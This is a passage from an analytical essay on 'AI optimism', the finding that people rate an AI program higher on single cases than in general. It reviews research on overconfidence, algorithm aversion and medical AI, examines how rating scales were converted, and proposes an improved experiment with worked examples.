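Another study of how people judge others offers some evidence for the same conclusion. Carl Martin Allwood and Henry Montgomery (1987), whose results Gigerenzer and colleagues report, had participants judge how difficult each of 80 questions would be for their peers. These judgments implied that peers would get 57% right. The true figure was 61%, while participants' confidence in their own answers averaged 74%. Apparently, considering questions one by one doesn't always make other people seem more capable than they are.

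Brenner and colleagues also dispute the implication of Gigerenzer's theory that confidence should match accuracy when researchers pick questions at random, as it did for the German cities. When Griffin and Tversky used random pairs of American states, people were 75% confident about which had the larger population and right 68% of the time. The two camps disagree about whether confidence is too high, but they nearly agree on why it exceeds the estimated total. Both hold that people consult different information for the two judgments.

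### The missing gap in self-ratings

If people rated single cases higher than totals regardless of what they were rating, participants in the income experiment should have rated themselves higher on single cases too. Averaging over all 240 participants gives a more precise estimate than any one group of sixty, and their self-ratings were about a quarter of a point lower on single cases than on totals. The 95% confidence interval for this gap, calculated from the reported statistics, is roughly −2 to +2 points. Based on the quiz experiments, we would have expected a gap of 16 points or more.

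The smaller rise in self-ratings counts against the general explanation, and their higher starting level, which left less room to rise, can't fully account for it. The groups with data charts, alone or together with performance charts, began by rating the program at about 71.5%, almost the same as the initial self-rating of the group without charts. Their ratings of the program rose by 6.5 and 8.5 points on the cases, while the self-ratings rose by 2.7. However, the groups being compared had seen different information.

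Brenner's findings suggest a better defense. Most people have some idea of what lawyers and shop assistants earn. When asked in general whether they can judge incomes, they can imagine trying it on a few people, so they use much the same knowledge before the task as during it. They cannot try out an unfamiliar program in their heads, so they have to base their general rating of it on something else, such as the reputation of AI. The records then give them new evidence. On this reading, the gap appears when the two ratings rest on different evidence, and it does not appear in self-ratings because the evidence for both is nearly the same. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because Spitzer and Holstein did not ask participants what they had in mind.

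The explanation about AI has the opposite problem, since two of its three proposed mechanisms should raise self-ratings as well. Spitzer and Holstein discuss why opinions about oneself might be more stable, but only to explain why charts loosened the link between general and case ratings for the AI and not for the self. They argue that people's opinions of their own abilities are part of their identity, so people protect them against bad news. An AI is only a tool, so people have no such reason to resist changing their minds about it. This doesn't explain why self-ratings lack the gap between single cases and the general rating. AI optimism is a higher rating on single cases, and people who protect their self-image should welcome a higher rating of themselves.

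The two researchers also point out that people have a lifetime of experience with themselves and very little with AI, so their opinions of AI are easier to change. This explanation works better because it shows how a vivid or nearby case could raise the program's rating without changing the self-rating. But it also makes the effect much less about AI, since the same reasoning would apply to an unfamiliar person.

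### What a human partner would show

Suppose participants could hand each case to another person instead of a program. They know only that this person will see the same four facts, and they rate the person in the same two ways as before. The two explanations predict different results.

| Source of the gap | Expected gap for an unfamiliar human partner |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about AI | None, or clearly smaller than for the program |
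| Vivid details, or the nearness of a case | About the same as for the program |
| Justifying a choice to delegate | About the same, but only if participants can hand cases over |
| Different memories for single cases and totals | Positive if people in general have a poorer reputation at the task than the records suggest |
| Too much attention to strength of evidence | Positive on records that point clearly one way, small or negative on the others |
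| The inside view | Positive if participants imagine the partner working through the case |

Under most of the explanations in these rows, a gap could also appear with a human partner. That includes the mechanisms that Spitzer and Holstein propose. If the gap were equally large with a human partner, "AI optimism" would be the wrong name for it.

Colombatto and Fleming's results give some reason to expect a difference. At least outside the emotion task, their participants judged a person to be less confident in single choices than an AI that made identical choices. But participants might also give a human partner a lower general rating, which could leave the gap just as large.

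Another test is to compare how participants rate a stranger and a colleague whose work they have seen for years. If the gap comes from knowing little about whoever is doing the task, it should be large for the stranger and small for the colleague. A bias about AI would give no reason to expect that difference.

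## The opposite view: people trust AI less on the particular case

AI optimism conflicts with decades of research on how people treat algorithms. In much of that research, people prefer human judgment even when a formula does better on average. Some of them seem to accept the formula in general but doubt it in their own case, which would give them a negative gap. Suppose a hospital tells a thousand patients that its AI diagnoses 87% of them correctly. They all believe it, but each thinks her own diagnosis has only a 75% chance of being correct. The average gap is −12 points. They can't all be right about themselves, because their estimates imply that the AI diagnoses only 75% of them correctly.

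### Patients who see themselves as exceptions

The best evidence for this view comes from medicine. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less willing to use healthcare from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. They attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the concern that an AI will overlook a patient's unique characteristics and circumstances. Longoni and Morewedge later wrote that people see AI care as "suited to treat an average patient" but not to handle an individual's circumstances (quoted in *Despite diagnostic advances, patients still wary of AI*, Healthcare IT News).

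Further experiments support this explanation. Longoni and colleagues found that people who considered themselves more unique resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, when the AI only supported a doctor's decision, and when the patient was somebody else. The last result is the strongest evidence, because people who simply thought medical AI was bad should have resisted it for other patients too.

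Mark Pezzo and Jason Beckstead objected that people in these experiments did prefer the AI whenever it was better than the human. In three of the experiments, participants compared a human provider with an alternative, either an AI or another human, for skin cancer screening, emergency triage or a pacemaker implant. They answered on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers meant a stronger preference for the alternative. When the AI was slightly more accurate than the human, the average answers were 4.6, 4.8 and 5.3. When it was much more accurate, they were 6.0, 5.5 and 5.5. Participants favored a better human even more strongly, but most evidently gave an AI's record some weight in their own case.

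In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) said they had never claimed that people always reject medical AI. They argued that people count being an AI against a provider, but that accuracy or price can make up for it. In one experiment, participants chose among providers with accuracies of 81%, 84% or 87% and prices of $20, $40 or $60. Being an AI had an average weight of −29.8 in these choices, accuracy 26.5 and price −2.2. The weight for being an AI varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 52.2. If it roughly followed a bell curve, about 28% of participants would have favored the AI at equal accuracy and price. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) welcomed the clarification and wrote that uniqueness neglect "holds great promise" as an explanation.

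Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge offer a rival explanation in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*. They argue that people resist medical AI partly because they find algorithms hard to understand, while wrongly believing that they understand how doctors decide. This probably explains some of the resistance, but not why it disappeared for other patients, since an algorithm is just as hard to understand when it treats somebody else.

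One review of experiments covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Its co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personalization, which is consistent with uniqueness neglect. In another review, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a fairly small average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21). They argue that this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly, and often results from how researchers study it.

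Neither review settles whether people trust an AI less on a particular case than in general, because most of these studies compare an AI with a human rather than two ratings of the same AI. A patient can expect the AI to be right and still want a doctor she can ask questions. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that about 52% of participants in a study led by the University of Arizona would choose a human doctor over AI, but that figure doesn't measure how accurate they thought the AI would be for them.

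### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for overruling a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight, and then we learn that he has broken his leg. The equation has no term for broken legs, because they are too rare to matter in most predictions, but a sensible person would expect him to stay home.

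Meehl's book is nonetheless best known for defending formulas. It reviewed 20 forecasting studies and showed that algorithms had outperformed people. People find too many exceptions like the broken leg. In 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued that experts who are free to overrule a formula are wrong to do so more often than they are right.

Overruling a program on cases that only feel exceptional can lower accuracy substantially. Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions and is right 77% of the time, like the one in the income experiment. Someone overrules it on 20 of 100 cases that feel exceptional but are ordinary. The program would have been right on about 15 of those 20, so she turns about 15 right answers into wrong ones and about 5 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls from 77% to 66%. To keep accuracy at 77%, she would have to pick cases on which the program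 is wrong half the time, more than twice its usual error rate.

The professor's broken leg is a good reason to overrule the equation because the fact is certain, its effect is obvious, and the equation doesn't already include it. Few supposed exceptions pass all three tests. An admissions officer might reject a promising applicant because of a strange essay, but the formula may already include essay quality, and nobody may know whether strange essays predict anything. She also never finds out how the rejected applicant would have done. Almost everyone looks unusual to someone who knows enough about them, which may be why patients so easily see themselves as exceptions.

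Recht (2025) explains why the formula consistently does better in these comparisons. Statistical rules beat human intuition "almost by definition" when there are only a few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and researchers score decisions only on average. But a patient cares about her own diagnosis, not the average. Although this doesn't make her a better judge of that diagnosis, it helps explain why an accuracy figure may not reassure her.

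Participants in the income experiment had little chance to find a broken leg, because they saw only a few standard facts about a stranger and the program could use all of them. A patient knows a great deal about herself that she may doubt the AI will use. This could be why the two lines of research got different results, but no study described here varied how much information people had that the AI didn't.

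### Losing confidence after an error

People may also doubt an algorithm because they have seen it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers and forecast how real students had performed, as a class percentile, from details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts for the same students. Participants first saw how well the model did on 15 students, how well they did themselves, both, or neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten more students.

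| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model (1 to 5) | Confidence in themselves (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Only their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Only the model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People who had seen the model's results trusted it less and chose it less often. Seeing their own results did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves, even though their forecasts for the bonus were off by an average of 27 percentiles, compared with 22 for the model. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when 1,036 people predicted how US states rank by number of airline passengers, where the model's errors were about half as large as people's. They also found it when participants chose between the model and another person's forecasts. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better,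 and this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

This is strong evidence that visible errors damage trust in an algorithm, but it isn't evidence of a negative gap. Participants who hadn't seen the model's results had more confidence in it than in themselves. Those who had seen them lowered their opinion of the model as a whole, and they chose between it and themselves before seeing any of the students on whom their bonus depended. Their general opinion changed because they had new evidence. (Some loss of confidence may even have been reasonable, since a model that misses by 22 percentiles is not very good. Choosing something worse was the mistake.)

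Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey soon found a way to reduce the aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Perhaps people mostly want to be able to make an exception for a case like the broken leg.

### Rejecting confident accusations

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (December 2025) tested how people respond to an AI's verdict on a particular case. They had 373 people judge whether written statements were true or false. Each person read ten statements about events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline at work. Each statement came with the verdict of an AI lie detector, on a scale from a very confident "deceptive" to a very confident "truthful". Participants gave their own answer on the same scale.

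The researchers made the fictitious lie detector's verdicts right 54% of the time for one group and 89% for the other, and told each group the figure. They expected people to stay closer to the more accurate AI's verdicts when it was more confident, but people moved further away, especially from accusations. On a scale from 0 (deceptive) to 100 (truthful), participants' answers averaged 19.4 points closer to "truthful" than the AI's when it called a statement deceptive, and 5.3 points closer to "deceptive" when it called a statement truthful. After accusations, the gap was smaller for the more accurate AI (17.0 points) than for the less accurate one (21.8).

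Part of the effect of confidence is built into the scale. Someone who ignores the AI and always answers 50 will be 5 points away from a hesitant accusation at 45 and 45 points away from a confident one at 5. The averages also suggest that participants did take the AI's verdicts into account. The AI's accusations averaged about 25 on the scale and its "truthful" verdicts about 75, so participants' answers must have averaged roughly 45 and 69. Their answers therefore shifted about half as much as the AI's and leaned some 7 points toward believing the writer. Those two tendencies are enough to produce both average deviations, even if participants had no special distrust of a confident AI.

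People's changes still made the more accurate AI's verdicts worse at separating true statements from lies. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen true statement was rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie, where 0.5 is chance. The AI scored 0.90, but the people who saw its verdicts scored only 0.76. If they had toned down every verdict by the same proportion, the order of the statements would not have changed and they would have scored 0.90 too. With the less accurate AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI 0.54, which is not a significant difference.

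Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people overestimate their ability to spot lies, and those who thought they were better than the AI deviated more from its judgments (a correlation of 0.34). The second is that people hesitate to call someone a liar because they assume others are honest and know that a false accusation has social consequences. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* reports a study in which people were less willing to follow a medical AI when it gave them a good result, which suggests that a dislike of bad news doesn't explain the hesitation. Both findings could come from fear of the worse mistake (a false accusation in one case, a missed illness in the other), but that is a guess.

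The lie-detection study is an imperfect example of people accepting an AI in general but doubting it on single cases, because participants didn't fully accept it in general either. After the task, they compared their own performance with the AI's on a scale from 1 (the AI is better) to 10 (I am better). Those who knew that the AI was right 89% of the time averaged 5.95, slightly in their own favor.

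### Whether these findings contradict the gap

These findings don't directly contradict AI optimism, because none of the experiments compared a general rating of an AI with ratings of the same AI on single cases. But they make it unlikely that people rate AI higher on single cases under all conditions. The conditions in the income experiment differed from those in these experiments in at least four ways.

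| Condition | Income experiment | Studies in which people doubted the AI | Has anyone tested the difference directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose case it is | A stranger's | Often the participant's own, in medicine | Yes, for willingness to use medical AI |
| Stakes | A few pence per case | Health in the medical studies, up to $10 in forecasting, no bonus in lie detection | Not in these studies |
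| The AI's errors | Unseen | Seen by some participants in forecasting | Yes, for confidence in a statistical model |
| The AI's answer | Hidden | Visible in lie detection, not yet given when patients chose a provider | Not in these studies |

The most promising explanation seems to be that people judge AI differently when the case is their own. Resistance to medical AI disappeared when the patient was somebody else, and participants in the income experiment always judged somebody else. If so, a recruiter might rate a hiring program higher on each applicant than in general, while each applicant might rate it lower on her own case than in general. That would be a problem, since the recruiter usually decides whether to use the program. But this remains a conjecture, because no participant in the medical experiments rated the AI both on a single case and in general.

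Errors can't explain the difference as easily. Seeing an AI fail lowers people's confidence in it, but it could lower their general and single-case ratings equally, leaving the gap unchanged. It could even widen the gap if people blame the AI's failures on hard cases and then rate an easy one.

Patients resisted medical AI before it had given them any diagnosis, so hiding the AI's answer isn't enough to produce optimism. Seeing the answer doesn't always make people doubt it, either. Digital Health Insights describes a 2025 study in which 300 people who didn't know the source of medical advice rated the AI's above doctors', even when the AI's was wrong. Choosing to see the answer may also affect whether people trust it. In a 2024 lie-detection experiment by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues, which Loconte and colleagues summarize, people who had asked for the AI's verdict followed its accusations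 more often than people who received it automatically. Participants in the income experiment chose whether to hand over the case, not whether to see an answer.

The effect of stakes is the least certain. The medical experiments found resistance to an AI that assesses stress as well as to one involved in heart surgery, and they did not randomly vary the stakes of otherwise identical cases. They therefore do not establish that people are optimistic about an AI when little depends on it and wary when their health does. Two national surveys suggest otherwise, since most people trusted doctors more than AI but still saw potential in AI for diagnosing cancer, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Study Finds Most People Trust Doctors More than AI*. The surveys asked about a specific tool for cervical cancer, which is more concrete than "medical AI" but still not a single patient's case.

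## Whether the way of asking creates the gap

Some of the gap may come from how the questions were asked. Participants gave their general ratings by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, but they rated single cases on a slider. Spitzer and Holstein adapted the slider question from a different source, a 2023 study by Marc Pinski, Martin Adam and Alexander Benlian on how knowledge of AI affects delegation. A participant could hold the same opinion of the program throughout and still show a gap if her mild agreement converts to 65% and she marks the same opinion as 75% on the slider.

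### Turning agreement into a percentage

Spitzer and Holstein do not say how they turned the average of a person's three seven-point answers into a percentage. There are two obvious ways. The endpoint rule turns 1 into 0% and 7 into 100%, with equal steps between them. The proportional rule divides the answer by 7. For an average answer *x*:

endpoint rule: 100 × (*x* − 1) / 6

proportional rule: 100 × *x* / 7

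Both rules convert a 7 to 100%, but the proportional rule converts "Strongly disagree" to 14% and the middle answer to 57%, while the endpoint rule converts them to 0% and 50%.

The following calculation is not in the paper but uses its published averages. If the no-information group's general rating of 64.9% came from the endpoint rule, the average answer was 1 + 6 × 0.649, or about 4.89. Under the proportional rule, the same average answer becomes 69.9%, and the AI optimism gap falls by about half, from 9.8 points to 4.8.

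If the 64.9% came from the proportional rule instead, the average answer was about 4.54. The endpoint rule turns that into 59%, which widens the gap to about 15.7 points. So the same questionnaires could yield a gap of about 5, 10 or 16 points, depending on a step the paper leaves out.

Spitzer and Holstein may have used the endpoint rule. Their model defines the general rating as a number between 0 and 1, and a chart in the paper shows it on an axis that starts at 0. Under the proportional rule, the lowest possible score would be 0.14. This isn't proof, since an axis can start at 0 for any data.

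The endpoint rule is probably also the better of the two. Colman, Norris and Preston (1997), in *Comparing Rating Scales of Different Lengths*, had 227 people in England and Wales rate a shop, a restaurant or a public transport company on both five-point and seven-point scales. They suspected that simple proportion was the most common way to convert between such scales, and they considered it untrustworthy because only an experiment can show how people use a scale. They recommend multiplying a five-point answer by 1.47 and subtracting 0.40 to get a seven-point one, which is close to matching the endpoints (multiply by 1.5 and subtract 0.5). The middle answer, 3, becomes 4.01 under their equation and 4 if the endpoints match, but 4.2 under simple proportion. The difference was small in practice, however, and simple proportion predicted people's seven-point answers nearly as well.

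Colman and colleagues compared two scales with numbered steps, while the income experiment compared numbered steps with a slider. *User Experience Rating Scales with 7, 11, or 101 Points* reports a comparison closer to the income experiment's. Fifty-eight students in Turkey rated their course software on the same 13 statements in several formats, including a seven-point scale and an unbroken line from 0 to 100. After conversion by the endpoint rule, the seven-point answers averaged 45.9 and the marks on the line averaged 42.9. Low numbers meant agreement, so the students rated the software 3 points more favorably on the line.

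That is in the same direction as AI optimism, but only about a third as large. It may also not carry over to the AI slider, whose favorable end was its 100% end, since the students could have been drawn to the left end of the line rather than to agreement. Still, the averages differed even though these students answered identical statements in a single session. Participants in the income experiment got a new question as well as a new format.

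No rule converts mild agreement into a percentage. People's average answer about the AI's skills was 4.89, almost one step above neutral. If they would have expressed the same view as 75% on a slider, there was no gap.

### Subtracting the self-ratings

The self-ratings are the best answer to this objection. Participants rated themselves in the same two formats, and presumably the researchers converted those ratings in the same way. If switching from an agreement scale to a slider raises any rating by five points, it should raise self-ratings by about that much too. Subtracting the self-rating gap from the AI gap removes whatever the two gaps share.

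| Group | AI gap | Self-rating gap | AI gap minus self-rating gap | The same, if the endpoint rule was used and we switch to the proportional rule | The same, if the proportional rule was used and we switch to the endpoint rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | +9.8 | +2.7 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Data information | +6.5 | −1.2 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| Performance information | +3.0 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
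| Both | +8.5 | −1.0 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 10.0 |

(The first two columns of figures are Spitzer and Holstein's, and the rest follow from their averages.)

The difference between the AI gap and the self-rating gap hardly depends on the conversion rule. Switching from the endpoint rule to the proportional rule raises a general rating by one-seventh of its distance from 100%. In the no-information group, that adds 5.0 points to the general rating of the AI (64.9%) and 4.0 points to the general self-rating (71.9%). This halves the AI gap but only reduces the difference between the gaps from 7.1 points to about 6.

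Spitzer and Holstein do not test these differences, but their statistics allow a rough check. Averaged over the four groups, the AI gap exceeds the self-rating gap by 7.2 points. The paper doesn't report whether people with a large AI gap also tend to have a large self-rating gap, which affects the precision of that figure. Even in the least favorable case, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

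The separate gaps are much less secure. If the published figures used the endpoint rule, switching to the proportional rule would reduce the AI gap to 2.4 points in the data group, probably indistinguishable from zero, and to −1.0 in the performance group. The self-ratings would no longer look stable either, since they would average about 4 points lower on single cases than in general across the four groups. If the published figures used the proportional rule, switching to the endpoint rule would instead put the self-ratings about 4 points higher on single cases. So the "alignment" of the self-ratings, which Spitzer and Holstein present as a finding in its own right, partly depends on how they converted the answers. Under either rule, the AI's ratings rose more than the self-ratings did.

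This rules out explanations that apply equally to both ratings, such as people rating generously on sliders or becoming more optimistic about everything once a dreaded task turns out to be manageable. Neither would make the AI gap larger than the self-rating gap.

### Problems that affect only the AI's ratings

The comparison fails if changing the question affected ratings of the AI differently from self-ratings, which could have happened in several ways.

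The general statements about the AI and the self weren't quite parallel. Participants rated whether they had "mastered the skills necessary for the task", but only whether the AI "has the required skills". Mastery is a stricter standard and may have lowered the general self-ratings, in which case the true difference between the gaps is even larger than 7 points. But participants also rated whether they were "self-assured" about their own capabilities and "convinced" of the AI's, and it is hard to be convinced of the capabilities of a program one has never seen. Under the endpoint rule, answering one step lower on one of the three statements reduces the general rating by 5.6 points. If unfamiliarity with the program lowered answers to the "convinced" statement alone by one step, that would account for most of the difference in the no-information group.

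People may also have used the middle of the scale to mean "I don't know". Colman and colleagues note that researchers tend to prefer scales with an odd number of answers because respondents can treat the middle one as neutral. Someone who knows nothing about a program might well choose 4 on every statement because she can't judge it, not because she thinks it is mediocre. The endpoint rule converts her answers to 50%. If she later sees a record and chooses 75% on a slider with no neutral answer, her data show a gap of 25 points. If about 40% of the no-information group had done this and nobody else had a gap, the group's average gap would have been about 10 points. Fewer people would have needed a neutral answer when rating themselves.

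The chart groups provide mixed evidence on this. All three rated the AI about 7 points higher in general than the no-information group did, as one would expect if the charts gave people enough information to move away from the middle of the scale. But the group with both kinds of charts still had a gap of 8.5 points, even though its members had studied the program's accuracy and so had little reason to answer "I don't know".

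The word "suited" may raise ratings of a program more than ratings of a person. Spitzer and Holstein chose it because they wanted to measure capability rather than how likely a particular decision is to be right. But a tool can be well suited to a job and still often get it wrong, as a weather model does when it forecasts rain ten days ahead. Participants may have looked at a record full of ages and working hours, thought this was obviously work for a computer, and moved the slider to 75% without expecting 75% of the answers to be right. They are less likely to have thought of guessing strangers' incomes as obviously work for themselves.

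It's also unclear what participants took "this task" to mean. For each record, they answered "How well is the AI suited to solve this task?", but until then "the task" had meant judging incomes in general. Anyone who still read it that way gave a general rating twelve times, so their gap reflects only a difference in how the question was asked. This could explain why ratings of the AI varied so little between records. It can't be the whole explanation, because participants' ratings of themselves varied more even though the question had the same wording.

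Participants' slider ratings of the AI predicted whether they handed a case over to it, according to Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, a retitled version of the earlier paper on this experiment. Based on their regression, rating the AI 10 points higher roughly doubled the odds of handing the case over, with the self-rating and the perceived difficulty held constant. So participants probably didn't move the AI slider at random. But someone who considers the AI well suited to every record will also hand over more of them, so the result doesn't show whether people were thinking about the record or about the whole job.

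Finally, every participant gave the general rating only once, before rating the single cases. If the researchers had asked for it again after the twelfth record, the no-information group might have rated the program at 75% in general too. If so, the gap would come from people revising their first opinion once they understood the job, not from rating single cases. The self-ratings can't rule this out, because people had more to learn about the program than about themselves.

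### A better way to ask

The easiest improvement would be to use the slider both times. Before the task, participants could rate how well suited the AI is to judging incomes from records like these, on the same scale from 0% to 100%. The two ratings could then be compared without conversion, but "suited" would still be vague.

It would be better to ask about correct answers. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) provides a precedent. Its participants worked with an AI on grammar, travel and questions about images, and the researchers measured how strongly they believed the AI would be correct. People with stronger beliefs were substantially more likely to delegate to the AI. The effect was largest for grammar and weakest for images, where people already delegated a lot. So people can answer a question about correctness, and their answers are related to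 whether they delegate.

A full experiment on AI optimism could go as follows:

1. Before participants see any records, ask how many of the next twelve the AI will get right.
2. For each record, ask for the chance, from 0% to 100%, that the AI is right about this person.
3. After the last record, ask how many of the twelve the AI got right, still without showing any of its answers.
4. Vary the order. A random half of the participants skip the opening question and start with the records.
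5. Ask the same questions about a human partner who sees the same four facts, and about the participants themselves.
6. Compare every answer with what the AI, the partner and the participant actually got right.

The totals and the chances can now be compared directly. If someone gives the AI a 75% chance of being right on each of twelve records, she expects it to get 12 × 0.75 = 9 of them right. A total out of twelve is coarse, since each record is worth 8.3 percentage points, but the rounding errors should largely cancel out over many participants.

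Asking for the total again shows whether people changed their minds or judge single cases differently from totals. If the second total rises to match the chances they gave, they learned something from the records. If it doesn't change, they hold two opinions at once, much like the quiz students in Gigerenzer and colleagues' experiments, whose confidence in single answers exceeded their estimated totals.

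A random half of the participants start with the records, which tests whether the general rating acts as an "anchor". If it does, this half should rate the records differently from those who gave a general rating first. The two halves should otherwise get identical instructions. The researchers should tell either everyone or no one that flipping a coin would get about six of the twelve right, since a similar reminder reversed the effect in Liberman's quiz experiment.

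The human partner doesn't need to be present, because a researcher can use a previous participant's answers to the same records. For each record, participants should rate the AI, the partner and themselves in random order, so that none of the three always benefits from being rated first.

Paying people for accurate ratings, which Spitzer and Holstein did not do, would also help. A standard method is to deduct money in proportion to the squared error, so that people expect to lose the least by saying what they believe. For example, if someone believes there is a 75% chance that the AI is right and says so, her error is 0.25 if it is right and 0.75 if it is wrong. Her expected penalty is 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75², or about 0.19. If she says 90% instead, it rises to 0.21.

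### One participant, worked through

Ines, an invented participant, answers the opening question by predicting that the AI will get eight of the next twelve records right, the partner seven, and herself eight. After seeing the records, she gives the AI an 85% chance of being right on four of them, 75% on another four and 65% on the rest, which adds up to 3.4 + 3.0 + 2.6 = 9.0 right answers. Her chances for the partner add up to 7.9 and those for herself to 8.1. At the end she gives the same three totals as at the start.

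| Whom she rates | Total before | Chances added up | Total afterwards | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 8 | 9.0 | 8 | 9 |
| The human partner | 7 | 7.9 | 7 | 7 |
| Herself | 8 | 8.1 | 8 | 7 |

Her gap for the AI is one case in twelve, or 8.3 percentage points, which is close to the gap in the income experiment. No conversion rule can have produced it. Her total was still eight after she read the records, so she didn't change her mind about the AI while reading them. If she had said nine, a change of mind would have been the natural explanation.

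Ines's gap for the partner is 0.9 cases, nearly the same as her gap for the AI. She apparently rates anyone unfamiliar higher on single records than in total, which isn't a bias about AI. In the income experiment, she would have looked like a clear case of AI optimism, because her gap is large for the AI and almost zero for herself. If the partner's chances had added up to 7.1 instead, her results would support a bias about AI.

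The last column shows whether her higher ratings were mistakes. For the AI they weren't, since the chances she gave for single cases added up to exactly the number it got right. For the partner, her totals were correct and her chances were too high. But the AI could easily have got seven or eleven right by luck.

Such an experiment would need about 190 participants, fewer than the 240 whom Spitzer and Holstein recruited. Half would answer the opening question, and half would start with the records. The 95 or so people in the first group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference between the gap for the AI and the gap for the partner. This assumes that the new questions produce gaps that vary as much as those in the no-information group (a standard deviation of about 17 points), and that a person's gaps for the AI and the partner are unrelated. Detecting a 3.5-point difference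 would take about four times as many participants.

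## Whether the case rating or the general rating is closer to the truth

The income program was right on 77% of the records that Spitzer and Holstein held back to test it. All four groups gave it a general rating lower than that, but their average case ratings were within three points of 77%. Participants seem to have started out too pessimistic about the program and become more accurate when they rated single cases, so "optimism" is a poor name for the effect.

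### The 77% as a yardstick

| Group | General rating minus 77 | Average case rating minus 77 | Chance that the general rating was closer on the sixty records used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | −12.1 | −2.3 | 8% |
| Data information | −5.6 | +0.9 | 29% |
| Performance information | −5.0 | −2.0 | 29% |
| Both | −5.5 | +2.9 | 40% |

The last column is a calculation from the published figures. The program's 77% refers to about 480,000 test records, but participants only saw records from a random pool of sixty, for which Spitzer and Holstein's results give no separate figure. On sixty random records, a program like this one could easily be right anywhere between 66% and 88% of the time. In the no-information group, the general rating would be the closer one only if the program got 41 or fewer of the sixty right, which is unlikely. In the other groups, the two ratings are close enough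 together that luck in drawing the records could have reversed the order. (So could the choice of rule for converting agreement into a percentage, at least in the two groups that saw performance charts.)

A bigger problem is that "suited" isn't a probability. The no-information group also rated itself at about 75% on the slider, although people in the pre-test judged only 57% of incomes correctly. If the slider measures expected accuracy, participants were almost exactly right about a program they had never seen at work, but rated themselves about 18 points too high. That is possible, since people are often overconfident. But people may also put a slider at 75% when they mean "fairly good", and then the match with the program's 77% is a coincidence.

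The no-information group saw nothing that depended on the program's accuracy, so it would presumably have given the same ratings to a worse program. If the program had been right only 65% of the time, the group's general rating would have been the accurate one. To find out whether case ratings depend on a program's actual accuracy, researchers would have to give different groups programs of different accuracy.

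Still, the comparison fits poorly with Spitzer and Holstein's interpretation of their results. They write that the bias arises "even when participants possess accurate general knowledge about AI limitations", but the general ratings in their experiment were, if anything, too low. They also recommend that designers warn users whose case ratings systematically exceed the AI's actual performance. In two of their four groups, the average user's case ratings didn't exceed it, and in the other two they exceeded it by less than 3 points. Lowering these users' case ratings to match their general ratings would probably have made the case ratings less accurate.

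### Getting the average right and spotting the errors

Someone's average rating can match an AI's accuracy exactly even if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose Asha and Ben rate an AI on ten questions, and it gets seven right. Asha gives every question 70%. Ben gives 60% to the seven questions the AI gets right and 40% to the three it gets wrong, so his average is 54%.

Asha's average rating is exactly right and Ben's is 16 points too low. But if they check every answer they rate below 50%, Ben catches all three mistakes and Asha catches none. Ben's squared-error penalty is also lower, at 0.16 per question compared with Asha's 0.21. The lie-detection study measured how often a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one. On that measure, Ben scores 1 and Asha scores 0.5, which is the score expected from chance.

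The comparison with 77% concerns only the kind of accuracy that Asha has. Spitzer and Holstein don't compare ratings for records the program got right with ratings for records it got wrong, but studies of chatbots do.

### Answers that people can read

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and his colleagues had participants read answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and judge how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these judgments with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer. The "calibration gap" is the difference between people and the model in how closely confidence matches actual accuracy. The "discrimination gap" is the difference in how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

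People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were, according to UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers's university. Longer explanations made them more confident in single answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. That couldn't have happened in the income experiment, where participants saw no answers or explanations.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence. This narrowed the calibration gap for all three models, although people's judgments generally remained less well calibrated than the model's. People also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an improvement and no improvement, were above 100 in two of the three experiments (overwhelming evidence of improvement) and 6.5 in the third (moderate evidence). The original explanations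 had evidently left out much of the useful information in the model's confidence.

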